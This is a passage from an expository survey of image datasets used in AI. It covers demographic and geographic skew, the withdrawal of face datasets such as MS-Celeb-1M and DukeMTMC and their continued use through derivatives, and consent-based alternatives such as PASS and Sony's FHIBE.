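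The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0 percent of the pictures. Africa, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, accounted for 3.8 percent, and South America for 1.8 percent. The number of pictures from a country correlated strongly with its gross domestic product (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation), partly because a populous country usually has both a larger economy and more people posting pictures.

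Language explains some of the skew. South America's share was 26.4 percent in Re-LAION's Spanish captions, so a developer who trains only on English captions makes the imbalance worse. Captions are also an indirect measure, because many name no place. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), which examined five datasets through their text, cautions that this method finds the places people mention, which may differ from where they took the photographs. Residents may also name their own town less often than tourists do, which would distort the count, though nobody has measured that effect here.

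ImageNet is skewed the same way. Yang and colleagues cite two studies that found that most of its pictures come from Europe and the United States, and that models trained on it do worse on pictures from elsewhere. Income matters within countries too. Basu and colleagues cite research showing that CLIP recognises objects less well as household income falls. A model trained mostly on pictures of fitted kitchens, for example, may not recognise a stove in a poor home.

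Yang and colleagues asked crowd workers to label the gender and skin tone of the people in 13,900 images, 100 from each of 139 person categories that were both safe and visible. Women were under-represented overall. People with dark skin appeared in an average of 6.2 percent of a category's images, and the exceptions followed stereotypes, with 66.4 percent for "rapper" and 34.5 percent for "basketball player". The share was also 51.9 percent for "first lady", because most of those pictures showed Michelle Obama.

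Balancing how often each group appears would not remove every skew, because a group can still appear disproportionately with negative content. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the perceived gender and race of 199.9 million human figures in the dataset. Men, and people whom the software perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related content more often than their numbers would predict. These labels are uncertain. Two people who checked 648 images agreed with each other only slightly more often than with the software.

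Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether models trained on the data show the same skew. A linear formula based only on how often men and women appear with particular words in the data predicted 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in versions of CLIP and Stable Diffusion trained on LAION-400M. This is a correlation, but it links the bias to specific contents of the data more directly than the earlier comparisons of dataset sizes did. The rest of the bias must have other sources, such as indirect associations or the way developers train the models.

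### Harm or scientific defect?

Volkov and colleagues found a photograph of a sidewinder, an American snake, labelled as a Saharan horned viper, which looks almost the same. They traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The wrong label made one test question worthless and a comparison between models slightly less accurate, but it hurt nobody.

Labeling a person's photograph with a slur wrongs that person even if nobody ever trains a model on it. The label is also a defect in the data, because a model can learn only prejudice from it. Prabhu and Birhane also cite critics who object to sorting people by appearance at all, because it revives the discredited belief that faces reveal character. That argument is convincing for labels like "bad person" or "philanthropist", but much weaker for "scuba diver", which describes what someone is doing and wearing.

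Most faults fall between these cases and cause harm when somebody relies on the result. COCO's labellers sometimes missed people in the background or behind glass, so a model loses a point on POPE when it correctly reports one of them. If a carmaker used labels with the same gaps to choose a pedestrian detector, it would penalise a detector for noticing a person in the shadows, and a pedestrian could be hit as a result.

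Similarly, a skewed sample becomes a defect when someone makes a claim it doesn't support. A dataset of British birds can leave out parrots, but testing a model on houses from a few rich countries doesn't show that it recognises houses in general. Harm follows when a product built on such a claim fails the people whom the data left out. Prabhu and Birhane cite studies in which pedestrian detectors made more errors on people with dark skin, and gender classifiers were most accurate on lighter-skinned men and least accurate on darker-skinned women.

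Measuring a skew can itself do harm, because somebody has to assign a gender and a skin colour to strangers, and a mistake can distress the person in the picture. Yang and colleagues therefore did not publish their labels. They proposed a web tool that would even out a category by leaving out some pictures of the larger groups. Researchers could use it to train on a more balanced set, but not to test whether a model fails more often on women, because that requires the unpublished labels.

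## What happens after a dataset is withdrawn

When faults affect so much of a dataset that its makers give up on repairing it, they may withdraw it, meaning they stop distributing it and usually take down its web page. Researchers also call this retraction or deprecation. It is the most drastic of four common responses to a faulty dataset.

| Response | What the makers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
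| Correction | Fix or delete the faulty part | ImageNet's team removed pictures from person categories after critics found slurs among the labels |
| Restricted access | Give the data only to people who meet certain conditions | Users of Re-LAION-5B had to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research |
| New terms of use | Keep the data available but rule out some uses | The makers of Labeled Faces in the Wild warned against using it to judge commercial products |
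| Withdrawal | Stop distributing the data | The makers of Tiny Images took it offline in 2020 |

New terms often come too late to matter. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), released in 2007, tests whether software can tell if two photographs show the same person. The best program was right 84.5 percent of the time in 2010 and 99.9 percent about a decade later, when companies were already selling such software. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, found that commercial systems accounted for 3 of the 38 results added to LFW's website before 2014 and 41 of the 49 added after 2016. LFW's makers posted a warning in 2019, but it has no legal force because they had never issued a licence.

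Withdrawal looks more decisive, but it has the same weakness as the other responses: the makers cannot recall copies that people already have.

### Three withdrawals

Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 for training face recognition software. It held about 10 million web pictures of almost 100,000 people, not all of them celebrities. Nobody had asked for their consent. After two critical investigations, Microsoft took the dataset's website down in 2019, in April according to Peng and colleagues and in June according to other accounts. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* it did so "because the research challenge is over", according to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2020).

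DukeMTMC was a set of videos that researchers recorded on the Duke University campus to test whether software could follow people from one camera to the next. The researchers broke conditions set by the university's ethics board by filming outdoors and by publishing the videos without protections. The dataset became popular for person re-identification, which means recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras, and critics objected to its use in surveillance. According to Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, its makers had never worked on facial recognition. They took the dataset down in 2019 and one of them apologised, but the apology did not appear on the dataset's page, whose address stopped working.

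The Tiny Images team handled its withdrawal more openly. It credited Prabhu and Birhane's audit with alerting it to the offensive content and wrote that such pictures harm efforts to make its field inclusive, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. The auditors had suggested the smaller step of reviewing the labels, as ImageNet's team had done. Deleting the slurs would have been fairly easy but would have left any offensive pictures that the search engines had returned for harmless words. The team instead withdrew the whole dataset and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

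### A study of nearly 1,000 papers

Peng and colleagues tested whether withdrawal had stopped researchers from using the data. From a list of 54 datasets of faces and people, they chose MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, the most cited of those that had been withdrawn, and LFW, which was old enough to show how a dataset's use changes over time. They then listed each one's derivatives, meaning datasets made by copying, cropping, relabelling or extending it, and models trained on it. They used Semantic Scholar, a search service for scientific papers, to find the papers that cited the original or a derivative. One researcher read a sample of these papers and recorded which data each one used.

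| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
| Papers sampled | 276 | 275 | 400 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 | 114 | 152 |
| Derivative datasets found | 8 | 7 | 20 |

Reading the papers was worth the effort, because a count of citations would have overstated the use of DukeMTMC by more than double.

For the two withdrawn datasets, the sample covered about a fifth of the citing papers. Sampled papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. Scaling up to all citing papers gives roughly 270 and 365 uses that year. The real numbers are probably higher, because the researchers kept finding derivatives that were not on their list and did not look at use outside published research.

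Some of the 2020 papers must have reported experiments that began before the withdrawals, but this can hardly explain hundreds of them, since computer vision papers usually appear within months. A bigger limitation is that nobody knows how many papers would have used the data if it had stayed online. Person re-identification was a busy field, and growth in the number of papers could hide a real effect. The study therefore shows that researchers kept using both datasets after withdrawal, but not whether withdrawal reduced their use.

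Earlier in the work, the same team had counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data and were published after its removal. Of these, 116 used a derivative of the dataset. Reviewers at leading conferences had accepted many of the papers.

### Derivatives and mirrors

Making a derivative dataset takes much less work than making a new one. The creators of DukeMTMC-ReID cropped people out of the original videos using position markings supplied by the original makers, and as far as Peng and colleagues could tell, a program could do all of it. This version became far more popular than the original and stayed free to download after the original was withdrawn. Researchers who wanted to compare a new re-identification method with earlier ones needed the same images.

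MS-Celeb-1M remained available in a similar way. Its labels were known to be unreliable, so several groups had published cleaned versions, and Peng and colleagues found five derivatives that still offered the original pictures. The year the dataset was withdrawn, a group at Imperial College London supplied one of these, with 5.2 million pictures of 93,431 people, as training data for a face recognition contest at a major computer vision conference. The Internet Archive and Academic Torrents, the site that later hosted NudeNet, also offered complete copies.

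Derivatives can also add harms that the original lacked. Of the 41 derivatives Peng and colleagues examined, 21 enabled a new application that raised ethical questions, such as recognising people wearing masks. Seven added labels to the people shown, including gender, race and "attractiveness". In 2007, LFW's creators could not have foreseen a version with face masks, and because they had issued no licence, they had no say in it.

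### Licences

Withdrawing a dataset can also remove the licence that limits its use. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution of the dataset or its derivatives. Microsoft had posted the licence on the website it took down, so a researcher who found a cleaned version of the dataset in 2020 could not easily learn that its makers had no right to distribute it.

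*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (Chen, Yoshida and Takada, 2023) seems too sweeping in treating any continued use of a withdrawn dataset as a licence violation. DukeMTMC had a Creative Commons licence that let anyone share and adapt it for non-commercial purposes, and that licence cannot be revoked for people who already hold a copy. Anyone who keeps using it may still be wronging the people in the videos, whose consent the licence did not cover. Ryan Merkley, then head of Creative Commons, warned in 2019 that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy".

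### Models trained on withdrawn data

Peng and colleagues found 21 code repositories on GitHub that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 20 were still available after the dataset was withdrawn. Three kept the restriction to non-commercial research, while the other 18 had licences that allowed commercial use. In online forums, developers asked whether this was legal. One answer was that nearly everyone assumes dataset licences do not bind the models trained on the data, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". These posts are anecdotal, as Peng and colleagues note, but they are consistent with the licences on GitHub.

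A model trained on a withdrawn dataset can matter as much to the people pictured as a surviving copy of the data. Dulhanty and Wong tested ArcFace, a face recognition model trained on the cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M from Imperial College London. They chose 1,000 people who were in the training data and 1,000 who were not, and used 50 photographs of each person from another dataset. Half of each group were women. The task was to match each photograph to the right person in a gallery with more than a million pictures of other people. The model succeeded 79.7 percent of the time for people in its training data and 75.7 percent for the others.

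That is about one extra correct match in every 25 searches, and the gap was 6.8 points for women and 1.2 points for men. The researchers sorted people by name, so some of those counted as absent from the training data may have been in it under a different spelling, which would make the true gap larger. But the model also found three quarters of the people in the absent group, so leaving someone out of a training set is weak protection against a good face recognition system.

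Dulhanty and Wong needed withdrawn data for this experiment, and argued that using it was justified because only a realistic model could inform the debate about consent.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the most widely used datasets derived from a withdrawn one. Each contains 60,000 small photographs selected from Tiny Images, which has been withdrawn. Researchers still use both as quick tests of new methods, and nobody has withdrawn them.

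Whether CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 should have been withdrawn along with Tiny Images, the dataset they were drawn from, depends on which of its problems mattered. The CIFAR sets avoid the slurs, because their makers discarded the old labels and had people assign new ones such as "airplane" and "cat". But part of CIFAR-100 shares the problem of using pictures of people without asking them. Its baby, boy, girl, man and woman categories contain 600 pictures each, or 3,000 in total. Most of these people would be hard to recognise at 32 × 32 pixels, so their complaint is weaker than that of the people filmed at Duke for the DukeMTMC dataset.

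### Evidence since 2021

Nobody seems to have repeated the count of papers for later years. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) warns that "zombie datasets" still circulate after withdrawal and are used to train new models, partly because other datasets include them, but it does not measure how often this happens.

The closest recent measurement concerns retracted scientific papers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports a search of peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers meant for training language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. The collection contained about 12,200 of them, nearly one in three. Among papers in health and biology, the share was 48 percent. In a checked sample of 145 retracted papers from the collection, 115 had no mention of the retraction.

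Journals leave retracted papers online on purpose, so a collection can include them without breaking any rule, while a withdrawn face dataset is supposed to be gone. In both cases, though, a notice on the publisher's website does little for people who work from a copy. A developer training on peS2o usually couldn't tell from the collection itself that a paper was unsound.

### How to withdraw a dataset

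Several groups of researchers have proposed procedures for withdrawing a dataset, and most begin with a public statement of the reasons. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) cites a case study of six prominent withdrawals in which the makers of three datasets gave no official reason. MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were two of these, because Microsoft's remark to a newspaper and the apology from Duke were not official notices.

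Microsoft's vague explanation for withdrawing MS-Celeb-1M can also mislead. Chen and colleagues list MegaFace, another face dataset, as withdrawn because its competition had ended. Readers who hear the same about MS-Celeb-1M could conclude that the data is merely out of date and harmless to use.

Peng and colleagues want makers to tell people explicitly to stop using the data, wherever the dataset or its derivatives remain available. At Duke, the makers could have replaced the dead page with a notice saying that the filming had broken the conditions of its ethics approval. The notice could have kept the licence, named the known derivatives, asked everyone to delete their copies, and given an address for questions. LAION came closer to this with its notices about LAION-5B.

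Scientific journals normally keep a retracted article online, clearly marked, so that readers can see what was wrong with it. *Managing Retractions and their Afterlife* (Curty, 2025) describes guidance that adapts this practice to research data. If the dispute is about who made the dataset, the repository corrects the record. If the data is unsound or fabricated, the repository may retract it. If the data breaks the law or endangers people and nobody can fix that, the repository removes it and leaves a "tombstone page", which records that the dataset existed but not why it was removed.

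This silence conflicts with the demand for reasons. Silence has some justification, because a detailed reason can point people to the harmful material, as a list of LAION's deleted links would have done. But a general reason, such as "these people did not consent", exposes nobody, and without one, users of derivatives cannot judge whether the problem affects them. A good tombstone page would therefore state the kind of fault without the details.

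Removal also makes it harder to study what models have learned. Peng and colleagues quote the critics Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who argue that if a dataset shaped systems in everyday life, researchers need some way to examine it. Usually, the proposed solution is for the makers to keep an archived copy and share it case by case for audits. This would work for Tiny Images, but not for a collection of abuse images, which a university may not lawfully hold.

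The hardest step is reaching the people who have the data. Scientists in many fields store data in shared repositories that give each dataset a permanent identifier. Peng and colleagues checked 38 datasets for such an identifier and found none. Only 6 of 60 sampled papers gave a web address or similar information about where to get the data, and in 42 of 446 cases the researchers could not work out which dataset a paper had used. Peng and colleagues suggest that dataset makers require anyone creating a derivative to get permission first, unless the makers have already approved that type of derivative. They admit that this adds work to a job that already earns little credit.

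Some makers have moved on or do not want to act. In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) propose that government agencies or industry panels publish lists of benchmarks that people should no longer use, with reasons, alternatives, advice on how to interpret past results, and a way for makers to appeal. They argue that AI companies have little incentive to abandon a test on which their models score well. They also favour partial withdrawal where it is enough, such as removing mislabelled questions and giving the remaining test a new version number.

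A benchmark is easier to replace than a training set because developers can run an existing model on a new test, but they have to retrain the model to replace its training data. A list of discredited benchmarks would not take any data offline, but reviewers and regulators could cite it as grounds for ignoring scores on those tests.

### What conferences and repositories do in 2026

Conferences have more influence than most dataset makers, because researchers need to publish. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023 (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*), which was still in force in 2026. Under the code, authors should confirm with a dataset's creators that it is still available for use, and should not use one that its original author has taken down, except to audit or criticise it. NeurIPS reserves the right to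 reject papers that violate the code, and refers authors to a list of withdrawn datasets.

The exception for audits would cover Dulhanty and Wong's experiment. But the rule has no provision for derivatives, and most use of DukeMTMC after its removal was through them. Someone who read the rule literally could still use DukeMTMC-ReID unless its creator had taken it down.

In November 2021, CVPR updated its *Reviewer Guidelines* for the 2022 conference with advice on papers that use withdrawn datasets. Kellenberger's *About Datasets*, a help page for conference authors, gives fuller instructions and names MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC-ReID, a derivative of DukeMTMC. Under these instructions, authors should generally avoid such data. If a fair comparison is impossible without it, they must explain why in detail and expect close scrutiny.

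The same page forbids reviewers from demanding a comparison on a withdrawn dataset. This rule may help more than the advice to authors, since a researcher who avoids DukeMTMC could otherwise have a paper rejected for it.

ECCV, the European computer vision conference, is more lenient about existing datasets in general. For 2026 it encourages but does not require authors to check how the data was collected and whether the people in it consented. None of these conferences appears to have published how many papers it has questioned or rejected on such grounds, so it is hard to tell how much the rules change what researchers do.

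Repositories could put a warning where people look for the data. Papers with Code, a site that listed datasets beside the papers that used them, kept its page for Tiny Images and added a notice that nobody should use the dataset. Longjohn and colleagues cite this as a good example, and recommend that repositories ask dataset creators for a standard withdrawal report and keep it at a permanent address. But Papers with Code has since closed, so even a good notice depends on the site hosting it staying online.

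Several popular repositories, including Zenodo and Mendeley, see their role as providing storage and do not review uploads, according to Longjohn and colleagues. Curty's search for withdrawn datasets suggests that repositories record little in a consistent form. She had no directory to consult, so she searched Google's dataset search engine for words such as "retracted" and found 40 records in five repositories.

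## Datasets built to avoid these harms

Researchers who give up a withdrawn dataset can use a cleaned copy of a scraped one, such as Re-LAION-5B. Other groups have built new datasets by leaving out pictures of people, by taking only pictures that anyone may reuse, or by asking everyone involved for consent and paying them. Each approach addresses only some of the harms, and the most thorough one has produced the smallest dataset.

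### Leaving people out

Many developers use ImageNet only for pretraining, in which a model learns general visual features before being trained for a particular job. In *PASS*, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) asked whether pretraining needs pictures of people. They used self-supervised methods, which need no labels. For example, a model might be trained to recognise that two crops come from the same photograph.

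The team started with the collection of 100 million Flickr items mentioned earlier and kept the 17 million pictures whose licence allows any reuse with credit. Removing broken and single-colour files left 10 million, and removing pictures in which software detected faces or bodies left 6 million. The team then took at most 80 pictures from each photographer and gave a sample to annotators, who earned 150 percent of the minimum wage. Over three weeks the annotators looked for people, names, number plates, signatures and offensive content, and flagged about 2 percent of the sample, or some 30,000 pictures. The final dataset has 1,440,191 pictures, each with the information needed to credit its photographer.

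The team compared PASS with ImageNet by pretraining the same model on each, freezing it, and training a simple classifier on top for each test.

| Test | Pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained on PASS |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's own categories | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 81.0% |
| Flowers | 90.2% | 89.2% |
| Scenes (Places205) | 50.1% | 52.8% |
| Dried plants (Herbarium 2019) | 42.3% | 46.5% |

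ImageNet had a clear advantage over PASS only on the first two tests, whose categories all appear in ImageNet. Removing people from PASS explains little of that gap. When the team built a version that kept them, 57 percent of its pictures showed people, yet most scores changed by less than two points.

A model trained on PASS even matched one trained on ImageNet at estimating people's body poses, scoring 64.9 to the ImageNet model's 65.0. But the team had first trained both models further on photographs of people from COCO, whose makers did not ask those people for consent. PASS therefore reduces the number of people whose pictures a developer uses, but some tasks still need pictures of people.

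PASS has no labels, so it cannot serve as a benchmark. The team also discarded the photographers' tags and descriptions, so the dataset cannot be used as it stands to train a model on paired images and text. Most of the pictures with a recorded location come from the United States, Europe and Japan.

### Blurring faces in ImageNet

Part of ImageNet's team tried a smaller change, obscuring the faces in its pictures. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) ran Amazon's face detector over the 1.43 million pictures from the yearly contest and paid Mechanical Turk workers to correct its mistakes. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures (17 percent), although few of the contest's categories describe people.

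In 20 categories chosen because the detector was likely to do badly on them, the human check reduced the number of missed faces from 2.15 to 0.95 per 50 pictures. CommonPool's default blurring relied on a detector alone.

The researchers trained 15 kinds of model three times each on the original pictures, pictures with blurred faces, and pictures with a grey box over each face. Blurring lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, and the grey boxes lowered it by 0.9. When models could make five guesses per picture, blurring lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Models pretrained on blurred pictures did about as well as the others on four further tasks.

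Accuracy fell much more for a few categories. With five guesses allowed, it fell by 8.9 points for harmonicas and 8.7 for masks, because both usually cover part of a face. The researchers tested each model on pictures altered in the same way as its training pictures, so scores on the blurred version are not directly comparable with older scores on the original. This matters when competing models are less than a point apart.

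Blurring faces reduces accuracy only slightly, but it also gives little privacy protection. Yang and colleagues write that it gives no formal guarantee of privacy, because clothing, height and surroundings can still identify someone. The blurred face itself may also be identifiable. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) describes neural networks that identified faces blurred with YouTube's tool more than half the time when choosing among 40 people, compared with 2.5 percent for random guessing. The task would be harder with millions of candidates, but a stalker or an employer may have only a few people in mind. Asano and colleagues add that anyone can put a blurred picture into a reverse image search and find the original.

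### Using only openly licensed pictures

PASS and blurred ImageNet mostly help the people in the pictures. Other curators have concentrated on the people who made them.

Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *CommonCanvas*, trained image generators only on Creative Commons photographs. They collected high-resolution copies of the Flickr pictures that PASS was drawn from, leaving out those whose licences forbid adapted versions. The resulting dataset, CommonCatalog, has 67 million pictures, of which 26 million are also licensed for commercial use.

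Fewer than a third of the pictures had alt text, so the team generated captions with BLIP-2, a model that describes images. They call this "telephoning", after the children's game in which a message changes as players pass it along. BLIP-2 described a drawing of Snoopy as a black and white cartoon dog with black ears. An image generator trained on that caption does not learn to connect the name with the character.

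The team compared its generators with Stable Diffusion 2, which Stability AI had trained on LAION data, by showing raters a prompt and one picture from each model. Raters preferred the two smaller CommonCanvas models 37 and 38 percent of the time, and showed no statistically significant preference between the largest one and Stable Diffusion 2. But the largest model has a much bigger network than Stable Diffusion 2, so this result does not mean that the two datasets are equally good. The CommonCanvas models were also weaker on faces, paintings and general photography, and their training pictures are about ten years old.

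Open licences did not keep copyrighted characters out of CommonCanvas. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man that a CommonCanvas model produced from prompts as short as "Spider Man". These are selected examples, so they do not show how often this happens. One likely source is photographs of costumes, toys and murals, because a photographer can license a picture of a man dressed as Spider-Man without having the right to license the character.

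Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) at Spawning, the company behind Have I Been Trained, built *Public Domain 12M* using only works that are out of copyright or whose owners have given up their rights. This also avoids the question of whether a generated picture must credit anyone. They gathered 38 million pictures, mostly from museums, libraries and archives, with others from Wikimedia Commons and the nature site iNaturalist. They removed scanned pages of text, small files and duplicates, and kept the half that a model trained on human ratings scored as more attractive, which left 12.4 million.

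Their checks for explicit pictures and ethnic slurs flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of the 38 million pictures, while LAION's filter flagged about 3 percent of LAION-5B. The checks differed, but much of the gap is probably because museum staff and volunteer moderators had already reviewed many of the 38 million pictures. None of these pictures' addresses appeared in Spawning's register of objections to AI training, compared with a quarter of the addresses in Google's Conceptual Captions.

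Meyer and colleagues also store the images themselves, so users do not have to download them from museums' websites and the dataset does not shrink when links stop working. Anyone can flag a picture, which is then hidden from public view until someone reviews it. The team then restores it or replaces it with a similar one, so that the dataset keeps its size and researchers can still compare results. The team does not report training an image generator on the dataset, so it is unclear how much picture quality would suffer from using it. The pictures over-represent Western countries and the past, so the dataset would be a poor source for learning what a modern phone looks like.

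Illustrators may care more about imitation than about licences. *Opt-In Art* (2024) therefore tried to remove all art from a large collection of photographs. It dropped pictures whose captions contained art-related words or that CLIP scored as similar to such words. In a sample of 10,000 pictures, this filtering reduced the number showing artworks from 315 to 72. The paper estimates that about a third of the pictures used to train an early version of Stable Diffusion, more than 191 million, contain art.

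Not all recent curators have given up scraping, and MONET still includes pictures from LAION.

### A photographer's licence is not the subject's consent

Even if the man who posted the beach photograph had chosen a Creative Commons licence, he could not have consented on his friends' behalf to the use of their faces. Prabhu and Birhane call the mistaken belief that a free licence resolves such concerns the "Creative Commons fallacy".

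CommonCatalog is open to this objection because it was not filtered to remove people. Public Domain 12M is less open to it, since many of its pictures show old paintings, objects, plants or animals, but Wikimedia Commons, one of its sources, has many recent photographs of living people. Of the datasets described so far, only PASS addresses both the photographer's rights and the subject's.

Licences can also fail to protect photographers. According to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), 69 percent of the pictures in the face dataset MegaFace had licences that prohibited commercial use, yet companies obtained the dataset, and its makers could not easily enforce the terms.

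### Asking and paying everyone

Sony AI tried to address all these objections in one dataset, FHIBE. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the dataset's 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. FHIBE is a benchmark for testing whether models work equally well for different people.

Participants sent in photographs of themselves through three data companies. Everyone who took part in a picture signed a consent form, written to meet the GDPR, which explained the risks and said the picture would be public. Participants had to answer two of three English questions correctly to show they could understand the forms. This makes their consent more meaningful but excludes people who do not read English. The data companies could not pay participants to recruit others, because friends might feel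 pressured to join. The team used an image generator to paint over bystanders, number plates and credit cards, and then checked every picture by eye.

The data companies had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median participant earned 12 times that. That multiple relies on estimated task times, which can leave out unpaid time, as the Mechanical Turk study showed, but it is high enough to leave a wide margin for error.

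Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. The team promises to replace a withdrawn picture with a similar one where possible. As with a withdrawn dataset, withdrawing a picture does not change the copies that people already have.

Participants in this dataset described themselves, so they knew what it would record about them. Most earlier datasets relied on strangers to guess the race and gender of the people shown. The team asked for pronouns instead of gender identity, because people usually share their pronouns openly, and for ancestry instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries. It published only totals for sensitive facts such as disability and pregnancy.

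*An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* points out that people who agree to be in a dataset have not agreed to every use of it. Sony's terms therefore forbid users from identifying participants or training race or gender classifiers, according to AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025). Sony can enforce these terms only if it notices violations.

### What the benchmark found

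Xiang and colleagues tested models for eight tasks, such as finding faces and checking whether two photographs show the same person. Models tended to do best on younger people, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst on older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. The pattern varied a good deal between models.

The detailed descriptions helped explain some of the gaps. Face detectors did worse on people who use "he", and for one detector an important reason was baldness, which makes the edge of a face harder to find. Programs that match faces did worse on people who use "she", whose hairstyles varied more from picture to picture. A developer could address the face-matching gap by making the program less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more women's faces.

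The team also tested CLIP and BLIP-2. CLIP gave a gender-neutral label to 69 percent of people who use "he" and to 38 percent of those who use "she". BLIP-2 sometimes output "drug dealer" or "prostitute" when asked about people's occupations, following stereotypes about gender and ancestry. It was also about five times as likely to get the gender wrong for people who use "she". BLIP-2 generated the captions for CommonCatalog, so some of these errors may have entered that dataset, though nobody seems to have counted them.

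FHIBE has limits as a test. Its subjects tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the picture, and many models scored higher on it than on scraped benchmarks, so a good score may overstate how well a model works on a crowded street. The team left out children because getting their consent is very difficult, so the benchmark cannot be used to test whether a detector misses them. It also has few pictures for some comparisons. Sorting people by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone together gives 1,234 groups, with a median of nine pictures per group.

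### What consent costs

Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, or $10.75 each, and about $450,000 more for checking, legal services and a data platform. It kept 10,318 of the pictures, at a total cost of about $74 each, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. Xiang told AIhub that the work took three years and was harder than the team had expected.

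The team discarded one in five of the pictures it bought because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 as suspicious, because the sender might not have been the person shown. The team suspects that the data companies attracted some of this fraud by paying more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people. In a final check of 400 of the remaining participants, a specialist found pictures of 14 online and removed them from the dataset. At that rate, more than 50 of the unchecked participants would also have pictures online. Some may have posted their own photographs, but others may be in the dataset without knowing.

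Pictures without people are cheaper. GeoDE, a dataset of 61,940 pictures, cost $1.08 each, again without researchers' time.

These prices allow a rough cost estimate for a dataset as large as LAION-5B. If 19 percent of its pictures showed faces, as Hong and colleagues found in CommonPool, 1.1 billion pictures would need the subjects' consent. These would cost about $12 billion at Sony's price per picture, and the rest would cost about $5 billion at GeoDE's. With five pictures per person, as in FHIBE, the project would need over 200 million participants, roughly the population of Brazil. A training set would not need such detailed descriptions, so the real cost might be much lower, but finding the participants would be no easier.

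### From thousands of pictures to billions

| Dataset | Pictures | Main harm it addresses | Use it suits | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | 10,318 | No consent or pay | Testing models for bias | No children, some possible fraud |
| Face-blurred ImageNet | 1.4 million | Recognisable faces | Training and testing object recognition | Copyright, wrong labels, other clues to identity |
| PASS | 1.4 million | People shown without consent | Pretraining without labels | No captions, Western skew |
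| Public Domain 12M | 12.4 million | Copyright | Training image generators | Some living people, old and Western pictures |
| CommonCatalog | 67 million | Copyright | Training image generators | People who did not consent, unclear duty to credit |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | None | Training general models | Nearly all the harms described so far |

A benchmark can be as small as POPE, which uses only 500 photographs. A few thousand pictures used with consent are therefore enough for many tests, so the case for scraping pictures of people to build benchmarks is already weak.

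General models have so far needed much more data, though perhaps less than developers assumed. Gokaslan and colleagues trained versions of Stable Diffusion 2 on random parts of LAION's data. Models trained on 10 million pairs scored about as well on automatic measures of picture quality as those trained on 1.1 billion, and quality dropped only at 1 million. They suspect that the network was too small to benefit from more data. If so, larger generators may still need larger datasets. Public Domain 12M and CommonCatalog each have more than 10 million pictures.

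But these generators also needed a text encoder to process prompts, and other developers had trained the one in CommonCanvas on LAION's data. Dataset size seems to matter more for encoders of that kind, as Google's experiment with ALIGN suggested. CommonCanvas therefore avoided scraped pictures in one component but still relied on them in another. *Opt-In Art* avoids this reliance by using BERT, an encoder trained only on text.

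### Why careful collection is rare

For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had tried to build fair datasets of pictures, text or both. Most of the obstacles the interviewees described were practical.

Money was an obstacle at every stage. One curator struggled to find enough medical experts to label scans, even at $75 to $100 an hour. Another spent two years downloading files by hand because the source did not allow scraping. Few funders wanted to pay to maintain a dataset after its release.

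Researchers also get little credit for the work. One called data "a second-class citizen" in the field, where new models bring more recognition. Some doubted that anyone would train on a fair dataset unless it was very large, and two of them turned to small evaluation sets instead. This may partly explain why the most careful project so far is a benchmark.

Curators also faced legal risks. One worked on a clinical dataset before learning that French privacy rules prevented its release. Others published only links to avoid breaking copyright, but the links later stopped working. Curators who wanted to pay workers fairly could not always confirm that they had, because some data companies kept pay confidential.

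The interviews cannot show how common each obstacle is, and most of the curators were from North America and Europe. Sony funded the study, and several of the researchers worked on FHIBE, so they had an interest in showing that such work is hard. But Sony's costs support that conclusion, and a university group without a company's lawyers would probably find the work even harder.

### Do synthetic pictures escape the problem?

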